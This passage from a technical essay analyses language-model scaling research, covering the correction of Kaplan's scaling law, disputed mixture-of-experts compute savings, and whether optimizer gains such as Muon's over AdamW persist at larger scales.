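The largest single correction comes from counting the model's last layer, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for each of about 50,000 tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both the model size and the compute. It accounts for 8 percent of the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained but 94 percent of the smallest. Leaving it out therefore made the best models for small compute budgets look much smaller than they were, so the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it does.

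Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. This was longer than the ideal training run for some small models, so they needed extra text to complete it. As a result, the best model size for a small compute budget seemed smaller, and the best amount of text larger, than they really were. Large batches had a similar effect because they left small models with only a few hundred training steps.

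The learning rate schedule, the suspected cause of Kaplan's error, mattered little. Matching it to each budget changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the final experiment reached an exponent of 0.50 without lowering the learning rate at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* still attributes the error to unfinished training runs, an explanation that fits poorly with these results.

In the same experiments, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets but hardly at all at the largest. Lowering the learning rate over the run became more useful as compute grew. Settings that hurt only the small models can therefore produce a false scaling law, even if every measurement is accurate.

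In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) found the counting problem mostly by algebra. They removed the parameters that represent the vocabulary from the refitted Chinchilla formula, as Kaplan and colleagues had done in their own counts, and simulated models in Kaplan's range of sizes, from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. This gave an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants, although the exponent is close to 0.5 when all parameters are counted. They then trained five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters.

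They need only one cause, rather than the three that Porian and colleagues give, partly because they set out to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues also closely reproduced that figure, getting 0.72, when they tuned the optimizer without fixing the counting and warmup problems. Both groups conclude that the counting matters and that the learning-rate schedule is not the main cause.

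### How much compute the correction needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the Chinchilla study used 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP. This can't include training the Chinchilla model itself, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The later studies used far less compute.

| Work | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Five tiny models, with their learning-rate search (Pearce and Song) | about 10^17 |
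| Final experiment on one dataset (Porian and colleagues) | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Search for optimizer settings (Porian and colleagues) | 2.0 × 10^20 |
| All experiments (Porian and colleagues) | 3.0 × 10^21 |
| Chinchilla scaling study (Barnett's estimate) | 1.05 × 10^23 |

The final experiment and the search behind it together used about 300 times less compute than the Chinchilla study. No run in that experiment exceeded 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP. Chinchilla's budget was about 23,000 times larger, yet the fitted rule predicted the best model size for that budget to within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size. Porian and colleagues worked at roughly the same scale as Kaplan and colleagues, so the original study had enough compute to get the right answer.

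Porian and colleagues had the advantage of knowing which exponent they were looking for. They also tuned their settings on runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could have favoured the Chinchilla answer, but they estimated that ideal tuning would move the exponent by less than 0.032. A researcher in 2020 would have had to work out which of many routine choices were distorting the result, and failed attempts would have used more compute. Even so, ten times the total compute Porian and colleagues used would have been less than a third of what the Chinchilla study used.

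Larger experiments let Hoffmann and colleagues find the right scaling rule without correctly explaining why Kaplan's was wrong. As models grow, the last layer becomes a negligible part of them, a fixed warmup becomes short enough, and the optimizer's settings matter less. In this case, more compute substituted for a more careful setup, and a laboratory with less compute could have found the correction by tuning its small models properly.

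Using the correction requires no extra compute, but it saves more in larger training runs. A group training at 10^20 FLOP saves at most about a fifth of its compute, while one that had faithfully followed Kaplan's rule at 10^23 FLOP would save three quarters or more. Large laboratories also have reason to measure again how best to divide compute between model size and training data for their own models and data. Barnett estimates that Meta's scaling-law experiments for Llama 3, published two years after Chinchilla, used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP.

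### Did laboratories follow Kaplan's rule?

Porian and colleagues report that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, but developers did not necessarily follow it exactly. Hoffmann and colleagues describe developers making models larger while keeping the amount of text constant, whereas Kaplan's rule has the text grow slowly. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many of the models followed, and that their calculation therefore isn't evidence of what caused the historical gains.

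For Gopher's training budget of about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, Kaplan's rule recommends about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens. Gopher had fewer than half as many parameters and trained on more than twice as many tokens. Under the loss formula with its original constants, Gopher used about 4 times as much compute as an optimal allocation would have needed for the same loss, and a model that followed the rule exactly would have used 13 times as much. With the refitted constants, these factors fall to 2 and 6. If other developers departed from the rule in the same direction, M(C) overstates what they gained by abandoning it.

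## Mixture of experts: a gain whose size and slope are disputed

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules both assume that each token passes through all of a model's parameters, so a larger model needs more compute per token. A mixture of experts sends each token through only a small part of the model, so developers can add parameters without adding much compute. Published estimates of the training compute this saves range from less than twofold to more than fortyfold, and they differ on whether the saving grows with scale.

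### How a router sends tokens to experts

After attention, each layer of a Transformer applies a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In an ordinary, or dense, Transformer, this network has about two thirds of the layer's parameters, and every token uses all of them. A mixture of experts replaces this network with many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and adds a small router to choose among them.

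Each token reaches the layer as a list of numbers. The router multiplies this list by a table of weights with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score. Only the few experts with the highest scores process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores, and passes the sum to the next layer, where another router selects experts again. Training adjusts the routers along with the experts.

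In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) count 4d² parameters for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward network, or 12d² in all, in a layer of width d (the length of the list of numbers representing each token). With 64 experts of the usual size, the layer has 4d² + 64 × 8d² = 516d² parameters, 43 times as many. If each token goes to one expert, it still uses only 12d² of them, so the FLOP per token rise only by the router's computation. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token still works if we count only the active parameters, meaning those a given token uses.

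Newer designs use more, smaller experts. Krajewski and colleagues define granularity as the width of the ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 8, a model that sent each token to one of 64 experts instead sends it to 8 of 512 smaller ones. The experts use the same FLOP as before, but the number of possible combinations rises from 64 to about 10^17. *The power of fine-grained experts* (2025) illustrates the benefit with three topics in three languages. Covering every pairing takes nine experts if the model picks one per token, but only six smaller ones if it picks two, with three for the topics and three for the languages.

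### Why very small models are a poor test

The router's size grows in proportion to the model's width, while the rest of the active layer grows with the square of the width. With 512 experts and a width of 4,096, the router adds about 1 percent to the active parameters. At a width of 64, within the range Gundlach and colleagues used for their Transformers, it adds 67 percent. Krajewski and colleagues saw performance drop in models with a width of 256 and 4,096 experts, where the router had more parameters than the experts each token used.

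The router also has to spread tokens evenly. Otherwise, an expert that does well early gets more tokens, learns more from them and then gets still more, while others hardly train. Developers counter this by penalizing uneven use or adjusting each expert's score. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, found that poor balance raised the loss and changed which size of expert worked best. At large budgets, their mixtures of experts needed much larger batches than dense models, because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch. A small run with 16,000 tokens per step would give each of 64 experts an average of 250.

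A disappointing result from a tiny model may therefore be due more to the router, the load balancing or the batch size than to the method. For this reason, Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on mixture of experts and took their figure from other studies.

### The published estimates

| Study | Gain over a dense Transformer | Compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | at most 2, treated as constant | none stated | five earlier studies |
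| Tian and colleagues | over 7, and rising | 10^22 | formula from runs of up to 3 × 10^20, and one larger comparison |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | 10^20 | formula from over 100 small models |
| Krajewski and colleagues | over 40 | above 10^25 | the same formula |

The figure of 2 is more a placeholder than a measurement. Of the five studies behind it, one found a gain of slightly less than 2, another suggested much less, and a third reported more but didn't compare models at equal compute. Gundlach and colleagues say newer designs might be scale-dependent and leave the question to future work. Forethought argues from the other two estimates that the gain probably grows with compute, though at an uncertain rate.

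Tian and colleagues, at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters. They varied the share of experts active for each token from 0.8 to 100 percent, on budgets from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At every budget, the smallest share gave the lowest loss. At any given share, the gain over a dense model grew with compute. Their fitted formula is

gain = Â^(a + d·log C + β·log G + γ·(log G)²)

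where C is compute, G is granularity and Â is approximately the active share plus 0.0163. The constants are a = 1.23, d = -0.0761, β = -0.117 and γ = 0.0167, and they reproduce the published results if the logarithm of C is to base 10 and that of G to base 2. With 3.1 percent of the experts active, a granularity of 12 and 10^22 FLOP, Â is 0.047 and the exponent is -0.65, so the gain is 7.2. Each further factor of ten in compute raises it by 26 percent. The added 0.0163 means that extra experts bring less and less. Even with an unlimited number of them, the gain at 10^22 FLOP would stop at about 14.

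They then checked the formula by training two larger models on one trillion tokens each: Ling-mini-beta, a mixture of experts with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. By the rule of six, training took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP for Ling-mini-beta and 3.7 × 10^22 for the dense model, a ratio of 7.1. Their final losses differed by about 0.01. By the Chinchilla loss formula, a difference of that size at this loss level corresponds to up to a fifth of the compute, so the measured gain is somewhere between 6 and 9. The paper doesn't make clear whether C in their formula means the compute budget of the mixture of experts or that of the dense model. The first reading predicts a gain of 6.5 and the second 7.9, so the result is consistent with both.

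The two models' average benchmark scores were also close, at 45.5 for the mixture of experts and 44.0 for the dense model. But the dense model did much better on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 48.0 against 35.7 for the mixture of experts.

Krajewski and colleagues had earlier fitted a different kind of formula, which predicts the loss itself:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For a mixture of experts, c = 0.47, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58, a = 18.1, α = 0.115, b = 30.8 and β = 0.147. The researchers fitted dense models separately, without the granularity term. The models had 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters and trained on 16 to 130 billion tokens. To test the formula, the researchers refitted it without the best-performing fifth of the models and then predicted those models' losses, with a typical error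 of 0.019. They did not report a large run to test the twentyfold gain.

There are good reasons to doubt that gain. In the study's own table of best configurations, the model for a budget of 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP has one billion active parameters, which means over 40 billion in total, more than ten times the size of the largest model in the study. The experiments used at most a comparable amount of compute per run, but on much smaller models and much more text. The constant c, which represents the irreducible loss, is also suspiciously low. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates of the irreducible loss from other studies that range from 1.68 to 2.01. At 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues predict a total loss of 1.50, below all of those estimates. Different text and different tokens can shift the irreducible loss, but probably not by this much.

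The long extrapolation is also fragile. Recalculating the gain from the paper's rounded coefficients gives about 19 at 2 × 10^20 FLOP, in line with the paper, but only 28 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, where the paper reports over 40. Rounding in the exponents could account for most of that difference.

This formula gives larger gains than Tian and colleagues' does, but they grow more slowly with compute. They rise from 20 to 40 over five orders of magnitude, or about 15 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, against 26 percent for Tian and colleagues. The two estimates therefore differ less at large budgets than at small ones.

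### Why the estimates differ

"Mixture of experts" covers many designs, and Tian and colleagues' formula can produce most of the published figures if we vary the design. The last column of the table is a long extrapolation.

| Share of experts active | Granularity | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | 10^20 | 10^22 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 12.5% | 2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
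| 3.1% | 2 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 13 |
| 3.1% | 12 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 7.2 | 18 |

A design that uses a quarter of its experts for each token gains about twofold over a wide range of compute budgets, and the gain grows so slowly with budget that it would be easy to miss in a noisy comparison. A constant twofold gain could therefore fairly describe the less sparse designs (those that leave a smaller share of the model unused for each token) and still be far too low for the newer ones. Granularity matters less than sparsity, and raising granularity from 2 to 12 increases the gain at 10^22 FLOP by a bit over a third.

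Differing definitions of granularity have also caused some confusion, since 12 in Tian and colleagues' definition equals 24 in Krajewski and colleagues'. Tian and colleagues find that the best value stays near 12 at every budget and that smaller experts give worse results. Krajewski and colleagues recommend 16 at about 2 × 10^20 FLOP and 32 at 6 × 10^21. These values fall on either side of the equivalent 24, but their recommendation keeps rising, to 64 at larger budgets. Scaling laws for mixture of experts also cover different variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier laws, none of which covers all five of total parameters, active parameters, training text, granularity and shared experts (which process every token).

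Differences in tuning may also explain part of the disagreement. Tian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size across budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, separately for dense models and mixtures of experts. They say that Krajewski and colleagues used the same settings throughout, and give this as one reason for the earlier study's larger gains. If those settings suited the dense models badly, they would have inflated the gain, but they could just as well have hurt the mixtures of experts and made the gain look too small. Nobody seems to have rerun the older experiments with better settings to check.

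The result also depends on what researchers hold equal. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that sparser models always did better when training FLOP was equal and model size was unlimited. When the total number of parameters was also fixed, there was a best level of sparsity, because a small model that uses few of its parameters has too little compute for each token. Li and colleagues (2025), one of the sources for the figure of 2, held total parameters equal. That is a reasonable test for someone short of memory, but it removes the main advantage of mixture of experts.

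Abnar and colleagues also report that sparsity lowered loss by about the same amount at every compute budget they tried. This suggests that the gain, measured in compute, grows with scale, because the dense curve flattens as compute grows and the same difference in loss takes a larger multiple of compute to close. Under the original Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss by 0.1 takes 2.1 times the compute at 10^20 FLOP and 5.2 times at 10^22.

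They also warn that loss is an imperfect measure of performance. On most tasks, sparse and dense models with the same loss did equally well, but sparser models did worse on reading comprehension. The researchers suspect that these tasks need more compute per token at inference. The Ling-mini-beta comparison only partly supports this, since the sparse model did much worse on BBH but better on the reading tests.

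### How far small runs can predict large ones

The first well-known scaling law for mixtures of experts got the direction of the trend wrong. Clark and colleagues (2022) varied model size and the number of experts but trained every model on 130 billion tokens. Their formula implied that the gain would shrink as models grew, and that dense models would win above about one trillion parameters. The fixed amount of text probably caused the error, much as a fixed warmup had contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' error. According to Tian and colleagues, the best mixture of experts for a given compute budget uses fewer active parameters and more text than the best dense model, about 1.5 times as much text at 10^20 FLOP. Training both on the same amount of text therefore puts the mixture of experts at a disadvantage. Krajewski and colleagues offer a similar explanation, but their formula predicts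 that mixtures of experts stay ahead at every size with 130 billion tokens, so it can't account for the reversal.

A laboratory that believed the 2022 formula would have had reason to abandon mixture of experts before its largest runs. Correcting the formula did not strictly require more compute. The later studies used modest budgets but let the amount of training text vary.

The result from Tian and colleagues is the best evidence that a gain that grows with scale can be found well below frontier compute. Their formula came from runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and it correctly predicted how two larger runs would compare, one about 17 times that size and the other about 120 times. If all 300 models had used the largest budget, they would have taken about 9 × 10^22 FLOP in total, less than a thousandth of a single run at 10^26. The growth was also easy to see within the tested range. For the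 best design in the table, the formula gives a gain of 2.9 at 10^18 FLOP and 5.1 at 3 × 10^20. At 10^15 FLOP it implies a gain of only 1.4, so a laboratory that screened ideas at that scale might have kept the method but would have thought it a minor improvement.

The dense model accounted for almost nine tenths of the compute in the final check. A laboratory can use a mixture of experts without training a dense model, but it needs one to measure the exact gain. Near the frontier, that takes too much compute to be feasible. Confirming the extrapolated 18-fold gain at 10^26 FLOP would require training a dense model with 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP.

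Ling-mini-beta used about 20,000 times less compute than a run of 10^26 FLOP. Comparing one pair of models can confirm the size of the gain at one compute budget, but not how fast it grows with compute. Tian and colleagues also fitted their loss curves without an irreducible loss term, which matters little over a short range but could distort a long extrapolation in either direction.

A more recent Amazon study, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), found that choosing a model based on FLOP can lead to the wrong choice even when the loss predictions are accurate. The study fitted a new scaling law to models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. At equal FLOP, the sparsest model in the tested range was again the best, with 98.5 percent of its parameters inactive for each token. But very sparse models leave chips waiting while tokens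 travel between the machines that hold different experts. In an example with four server nodes running for five days, the cluster could not deliver the planned FLOP once sparsity went above 96 percent. A less sparse model finished with a predicted loss 0.031 lower than that of the model that was best at equal FLOP.

Sarkar and colleagues then tested their selections in training runs of up to 250 billion total parameters, about three times the size of the largest model used to fit their scaling law. Comparing the models at equal hardware time instead of equal FLOP reversed their ranking by loss, as the combined model of loss and hardware had predicted. Small runs were enough to learn how loss depends on sparsity, but the researchers also had to calibrate their hardware model against measurements from real clusters, using runs with up to 18 billion active parameters. A laboratory without a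 large cluster would find this calibration harder to reproduce than the scaling law.

Memory limits who can benefit from mixture of experts. Ling-mini-beta has almost three times as many parameters to store as the dense model it matched. A group with a few graphics cards may run out of memory before it reaches the sparsity at which the gain is large, even if it uses a published design such as the small and shared experts of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

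## Small changes to architecture and optimizers: which gains survive scaling up

Mixture of experts changes a large part of the Transformer. Most other changes since 2017 are much smaller, and each typically saves less than half of the training compute. Researchers can test them in small models with little compute, but it is harder to find out whether the savings persist in large models. Careful studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether they do for optimizers.

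### What the changes do

Attention on its own ignores the order of the tokens, so a Transformer needs a separate position signal. The original design adds a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Rotary position encoding instead rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the comparison between two tokens depends on how far apart they are.

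Normalization rescales the numbers passing through a model so that they don't become extremely large or small. The original Transformer normalizes after each attention or feed-forward block, while newer models normalize before it. Newer models also use RMSNorm, which is simpler than the older LayerNorm because it doesn't subtract the average. With SwiGLU, the feed-forward network computes two lists of numbers and multiplies them together, so that one list controls how much of the other gets through.

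The optimizer is the rule for updating the parameters at each training step. It starts from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. The simplest optimizer, SGD (stochastic gradient descent), moves every parameter in proportion to its gradient. AdamW divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so that parameters with small gradients still move. It also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step (weight decay).

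### Ablations in a tiny model

Gundlach and colleagues tested these changes one at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. Each run trained on 20 tokens per parameter and used about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each version and compared the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that every version reached.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
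| RMSNorm before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sine-and-cosine position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, an older activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, both before each block | 1.09 |
| Best of three learning-rate schedules instead of the worst | under 1.05 |

Other estimates for rotary encoding range from 1.1 to 1.7. The researchers expect this gain to depend on text length, and they used contexts of only 128 tokens.

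Their evidence on whether these gains change with scale comes from the Historical Transformer, which reverts the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. Its scaling exponent is 0.089, compared with 0.093 for the modern version. They treat this difference as negligible, but it implies that the modern version's gain grows by about 11 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, so the gain would double between 10^15 FLOP and the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22. This is still tiny compared with the growth in the Transformer's gain over the LSTM.

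They also infer that none of the four changes has a noticeable effect on the slope by itself. This doesn't follow, because a growing gain and a shrinking one could cancel out.

AdamW and SGD had similar slopes in a separate test. But the researchers found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences, or about 16,000 tokens. Large laboratories use batches of millions of tokens so that many chips can share each step. The gain of 1.67 was measured with small batches, so it probably understates AdamW's benefit to them.

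### Why the gains do not multiply

If the four changes in the Historical Transformer acted independently, their combined gain would be the product of their separate gains, 3.55. Gundlach and colleagues measured 1.33. For the whole step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, the product is 21.7, but they measured 7.9. This second comparison is hardly independent evidence, because both the predicted and measured figures imply about a sixfold gain from the LSTM to the Historical Transformer. Nearly all of the shortfall therefore comes from the same four changes.

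They explain the shortfall by analogy with cars. A Model T engine could run much worse in a modern car than in its original body, because the other parts don't suit it. Likewise, an old component may perform worse in a modern Transformer than in the design it came from, in which case the ablation overstates the gain from its replacement. The direction of the shortfall supports this explanation. If the changes were redundant, removing one would do little harm because the others would compensate, and removing all four would do more damage than the product of the individual effects predicts.

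The size of the effect is less certain. The figure of 1.33 comes from curves fitted across many model sizes, but individual training curves gave 2.7 for the four changes together, only a quarter below the prediction. The second figure may be the fairer comparison, since the separate gains also come from a single model size. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, interprets an earlier version of the study as showing that small changes of this kind give less than 1.5-fold in total, then allows another factor of two for tricks the study left out.

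### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

Sanderson and colleagues call a method compute-independent if it brings similar gains at small and large compute budgets. They classify rotary encoding, layer normalization and FlashAttention as compute-independent, and the Transformer, mixture of experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent. FlashAttention performs the ordinary attention calculation in an order that suits a GPU's memory. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. Multi-query attention saves memory by letting several parallel sets of queries share keys and values.

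They tested five of these methods with nanoGPT, a small public program for training models like GPT-2, and trained each model for 50,000 steps. A method's gain is the number of steps the baseline needed to reach a given loss, divided by the number the method needed.

| Method | Gain, about 50 million parameters | Gain, about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
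| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention doesn't change what the model computes, so its true gain in steps is 1, and the measured 1.06 roughly indicates the noise. In both models, the combined gain from the three compute-independent methods is within about 6 percent of the product of their separate gains, a much smaller shortfall than Gundlach and colleagues found.

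The combined gain was 3.5 for the smaller model but 1.8 for a model roughly twice its size. By these measurements, the gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrinks with scale. The trend may not last, because all the runs stopped before the about 600,000 steps of a full nanoGPT run.

The reported losses and gains for the two compute-dependent methods contradict each other. In the larger model, the baseline's lowest loss was 3.542, while multi-query attention reached 3.535 and sparse attention 3.418. Under the study's definition, a method that gets below the baseline's loss has a gain of at least 1, but the published gains are 0.93 and 0.96. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from harmful at 50 million parameters to almost as good as rotary encoding at 110 million, which would be a stronger example of a gain growing with scale than the researchers claim.

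Either way, two methods and two model sizes are weak evidence for a general division. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an earlier account by co-author Josephson (2025), discusses only one compute-dependent method from the experiments, multi-query attention. This is an odd example because it mainly helps finished models generate text faster, and Sanderson and colleagues estimate its training gain at about 1. Josephson acknowledges that the classification relies partly on the literature instead of on tests at several scales. The team didn't test the Transformer or mixture of experts, so the experiments provide little evidence about his larger claim that the most important advances needed a lot of compute to develop.

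### Optimizers and badly tuned baselines

AdamW has been the standard optimizer for language models for years, and its best-known rival is now Muon. The parameters of a layer form a matrix, or table of numbers, and AdamW adjusts each entry separately. Muon treats the matrix as a whole. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M and decomposes it as

M = UΣV^T

where Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M acts in each of a set of independent directions. Muon sets all of these values to 1 and updates the parameters along UV^T, so weak directions get as large an update as strong ones. In practice, a few matrix multiplications approximate this step.

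*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer optimizers claimed to be 1.4 to 3 times as fast as AdamW, with eight claimed to be twice as fast. Several of the studies behind these claims took AdamW's learning rate from the GPT-3 recipe. Changing that one setting made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, which matches the speed-up claimed for most of the new optimizers.

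To compare the optimizers fairly, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten alternatives separately. They changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change did. They tuned models of up to 520 million parameters this way, then fitted formulas to predict the best settings for models with 1.2 billion. They measured speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss with the same model size, divided by the number the other optimizer used.

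Muon and other optimizers that work on whole matrices gave the largest speed-ups over AdamW, but the gains shrank as models grew. The speed-ups were up to 1.4 times at 130 million parameters, about 1.3 times at 300 to 520 million, and only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. At that largest size, Muon no longer improved benchmark scores. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. If the trend is real, a laboratory that picked Muon from tests on small models would gain nothing from it in a large run.

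The speed-up also rose with the amount of text per parameter, but part of this rise may come from measuring the speed-up in tokens. As a model of fixed size is trained on more text, lowering its loss by a given amount takes a larger percentage increase in tokens. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, lowering the loss of a model with 130 million parameters by 0.03 takes 12 percent more tokens at 20 tokens per parameter and 28 percent more at 160.

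A group with little hardware may choose a different optimizer from a large laboratory even if both tune perfectly, because it trains with smaller batches. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, concurrent with the study by Wen and colleagues, ranked two other optimizers above Muon. Wen and colleagues suspect that this was mostly because the benchmark's most carefully tuned experiments used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which suited the one to eight GPUs they ran on. Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000 tokens on 128 chips.

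### Does Muon's advantage fade?

The result at 1.2 billion parameters has a weak point, because the researchers checked their predicted settings with a full search only for AdamW. For Muon, they relied on their conclusion from smaller models that only the learning rate needed to change as models grew. A small mistake in Muon's settings would be enough to hide the gain. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2 percent difference in loss can correspond to a 40 percent difference in compute. On that basis, at a loss of 3, speed-ups of 1.4 and 1.1 differ by less than 0.04 in loss.

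Qiu and colleagues derived rules for changing the learning rate as a model gets wider and deeper, and found that weight decay should be inversely proportional to width. With these rules, Muon kept a speed-up of about 1.4x as models grew from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speed-up vanished quickly with model size when the rules were wrong.

A year later, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), including some of the 2025 team, reached a similar conclusion in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*. They link the fading gains to the usual practice of keeping weight decay constant. In a model with normalization, doubling every number in a weight matrix often leaves the output unchanged, so only the proportions between the numbers matter. A step of a given length changes those proportions less when the numbers are larger. Weight decay limits how large the numbers grow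 and so indirectly controls how fast the model learns. Their method, Hyperball, controls this directly by fixing the overall magnitude of both the matrix and the step.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Muon's speed-up over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, as cited by Qiu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | 2 throughout |
| Wen and colleagues, 2025 | 130 million to 1.2 billion | falls from 1.3–1.4 to 1.1 |
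| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4 throughout |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, constant weight decay | 1.2 billion | about 1.1 |
| Wen and colleagues, 2026, with Hyperball | 1.2 billion | 1.2–1.3 |

The last row compares Muon with Hyperball to AdamW without it, so part of the improvement may come from Hyperball. On a small public benchmark, Hyperball cut the steps Adam needed from 5,625 to 4,875, but it left Muon's at 3,325 and lowered its loss only slightly. Even so, both groups' results make it likely that at least part of the fading came from scaling the settings incorrectly.

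Wen and colleagues also report a run with 8 billion parameters, at about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, in which Muon with Hyperball reached a final loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. By the Chinchilla formula, that difference is equivalent to using 1.8 to 2 times the compute, a much larger gain than the 20 to 30 percent they measured at 1.2 billion parameters. They chose the settings for both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so an under-tuned AdamW may account for part of the difference in loss.

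Poor tuning of the baseline can also make a small gain look large. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a version of Muon that varies its weight decay during training. At the smallest model size with a full search of settings, only about 7 percent of its advantage over ordinary Muon remained once ordinary Muon was well tuned. The remaining advantage grew with model size, but across only three sizes, all with fewer than 51 million active parameters. A measured advantage can therefore include both a real gain that grows with scale and a false one from poor tuning.

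### Muon in large runs

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports the largest direct comparison here. Each run trained a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, on one trillion tokens, using about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, without sudden jumps in loss, but its batches were twice as large and its run started with small ones, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer.

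Companies have also adopted Muon for models they release. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Moonshot AI used it to train a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 5.7 trillion tokens, or about 10^23 FLOP. The company's much larger Kimi K2 uses a variant, and so does DeepSeek-V4, according to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026). These runs show that Muon works at this scale, and companies would be unlikely to use it for them if they thought it had no benefit. But without matching AdamW runs, we can't tell from these models how much compute it saved.

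Most plausibly, a well-configured Muon keeps a modest advantage well beyond the sizes at which it seemed to fade. Nobody has published a tuned comparison near 10^26 FLOP, and such a comparison is unlikely because two runs of that size would be so expensive.

### What a small experiment can establish

A small experiment can show that a component works and, if both versions are well tuned, roughly how much compute it saves at that scale. It can also expose a false gain with little compute, as happened with the GPT-3 learning rate at 100 million parameters. Repeating the experiment at several sizes shows how the saving changes with scale. Trying an idea takes little compute, but validating a small gain takes more. By the rule that Qiu and colleagues use, a 10 percent gain corresponds to a difference in loss of only half a percent, so tuning errors have to be smaller than that for both methods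 at every size.

Some overhead appears only on large clusters. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had a lower loss than AdamW after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in fewer hours. For a run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, Muon's extra calculations should in theory add only 0.5 percent to the compute. *Dion* (2025) notes that this estimate assumes no duplicated work, whereas the existing implementation repeated calculations on many chips.

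A method can also become less accurate as models grow. Muon's approximation works less well for very small singular values, and *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* reports that these values shrink with model size. The low-compute version remains accurate enough for most layers, but DeepSeek-V4 uses a more precise one.

Even a lower loss at the end of training may not lead to a better model after fine-tuning, the further training on specific tasks that developers usually do. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*. Models first trained with Muon did better after fine-tuning if the original training had used little text, and those trained with AdamW did better if it had used a lot. AdamW overtook Muon at less text per parameter in larger models. A laboratory that compared the two on small, briefly trained models would have picked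 the wrong optimizer for larger models that are trained longer and then fine-tuned.

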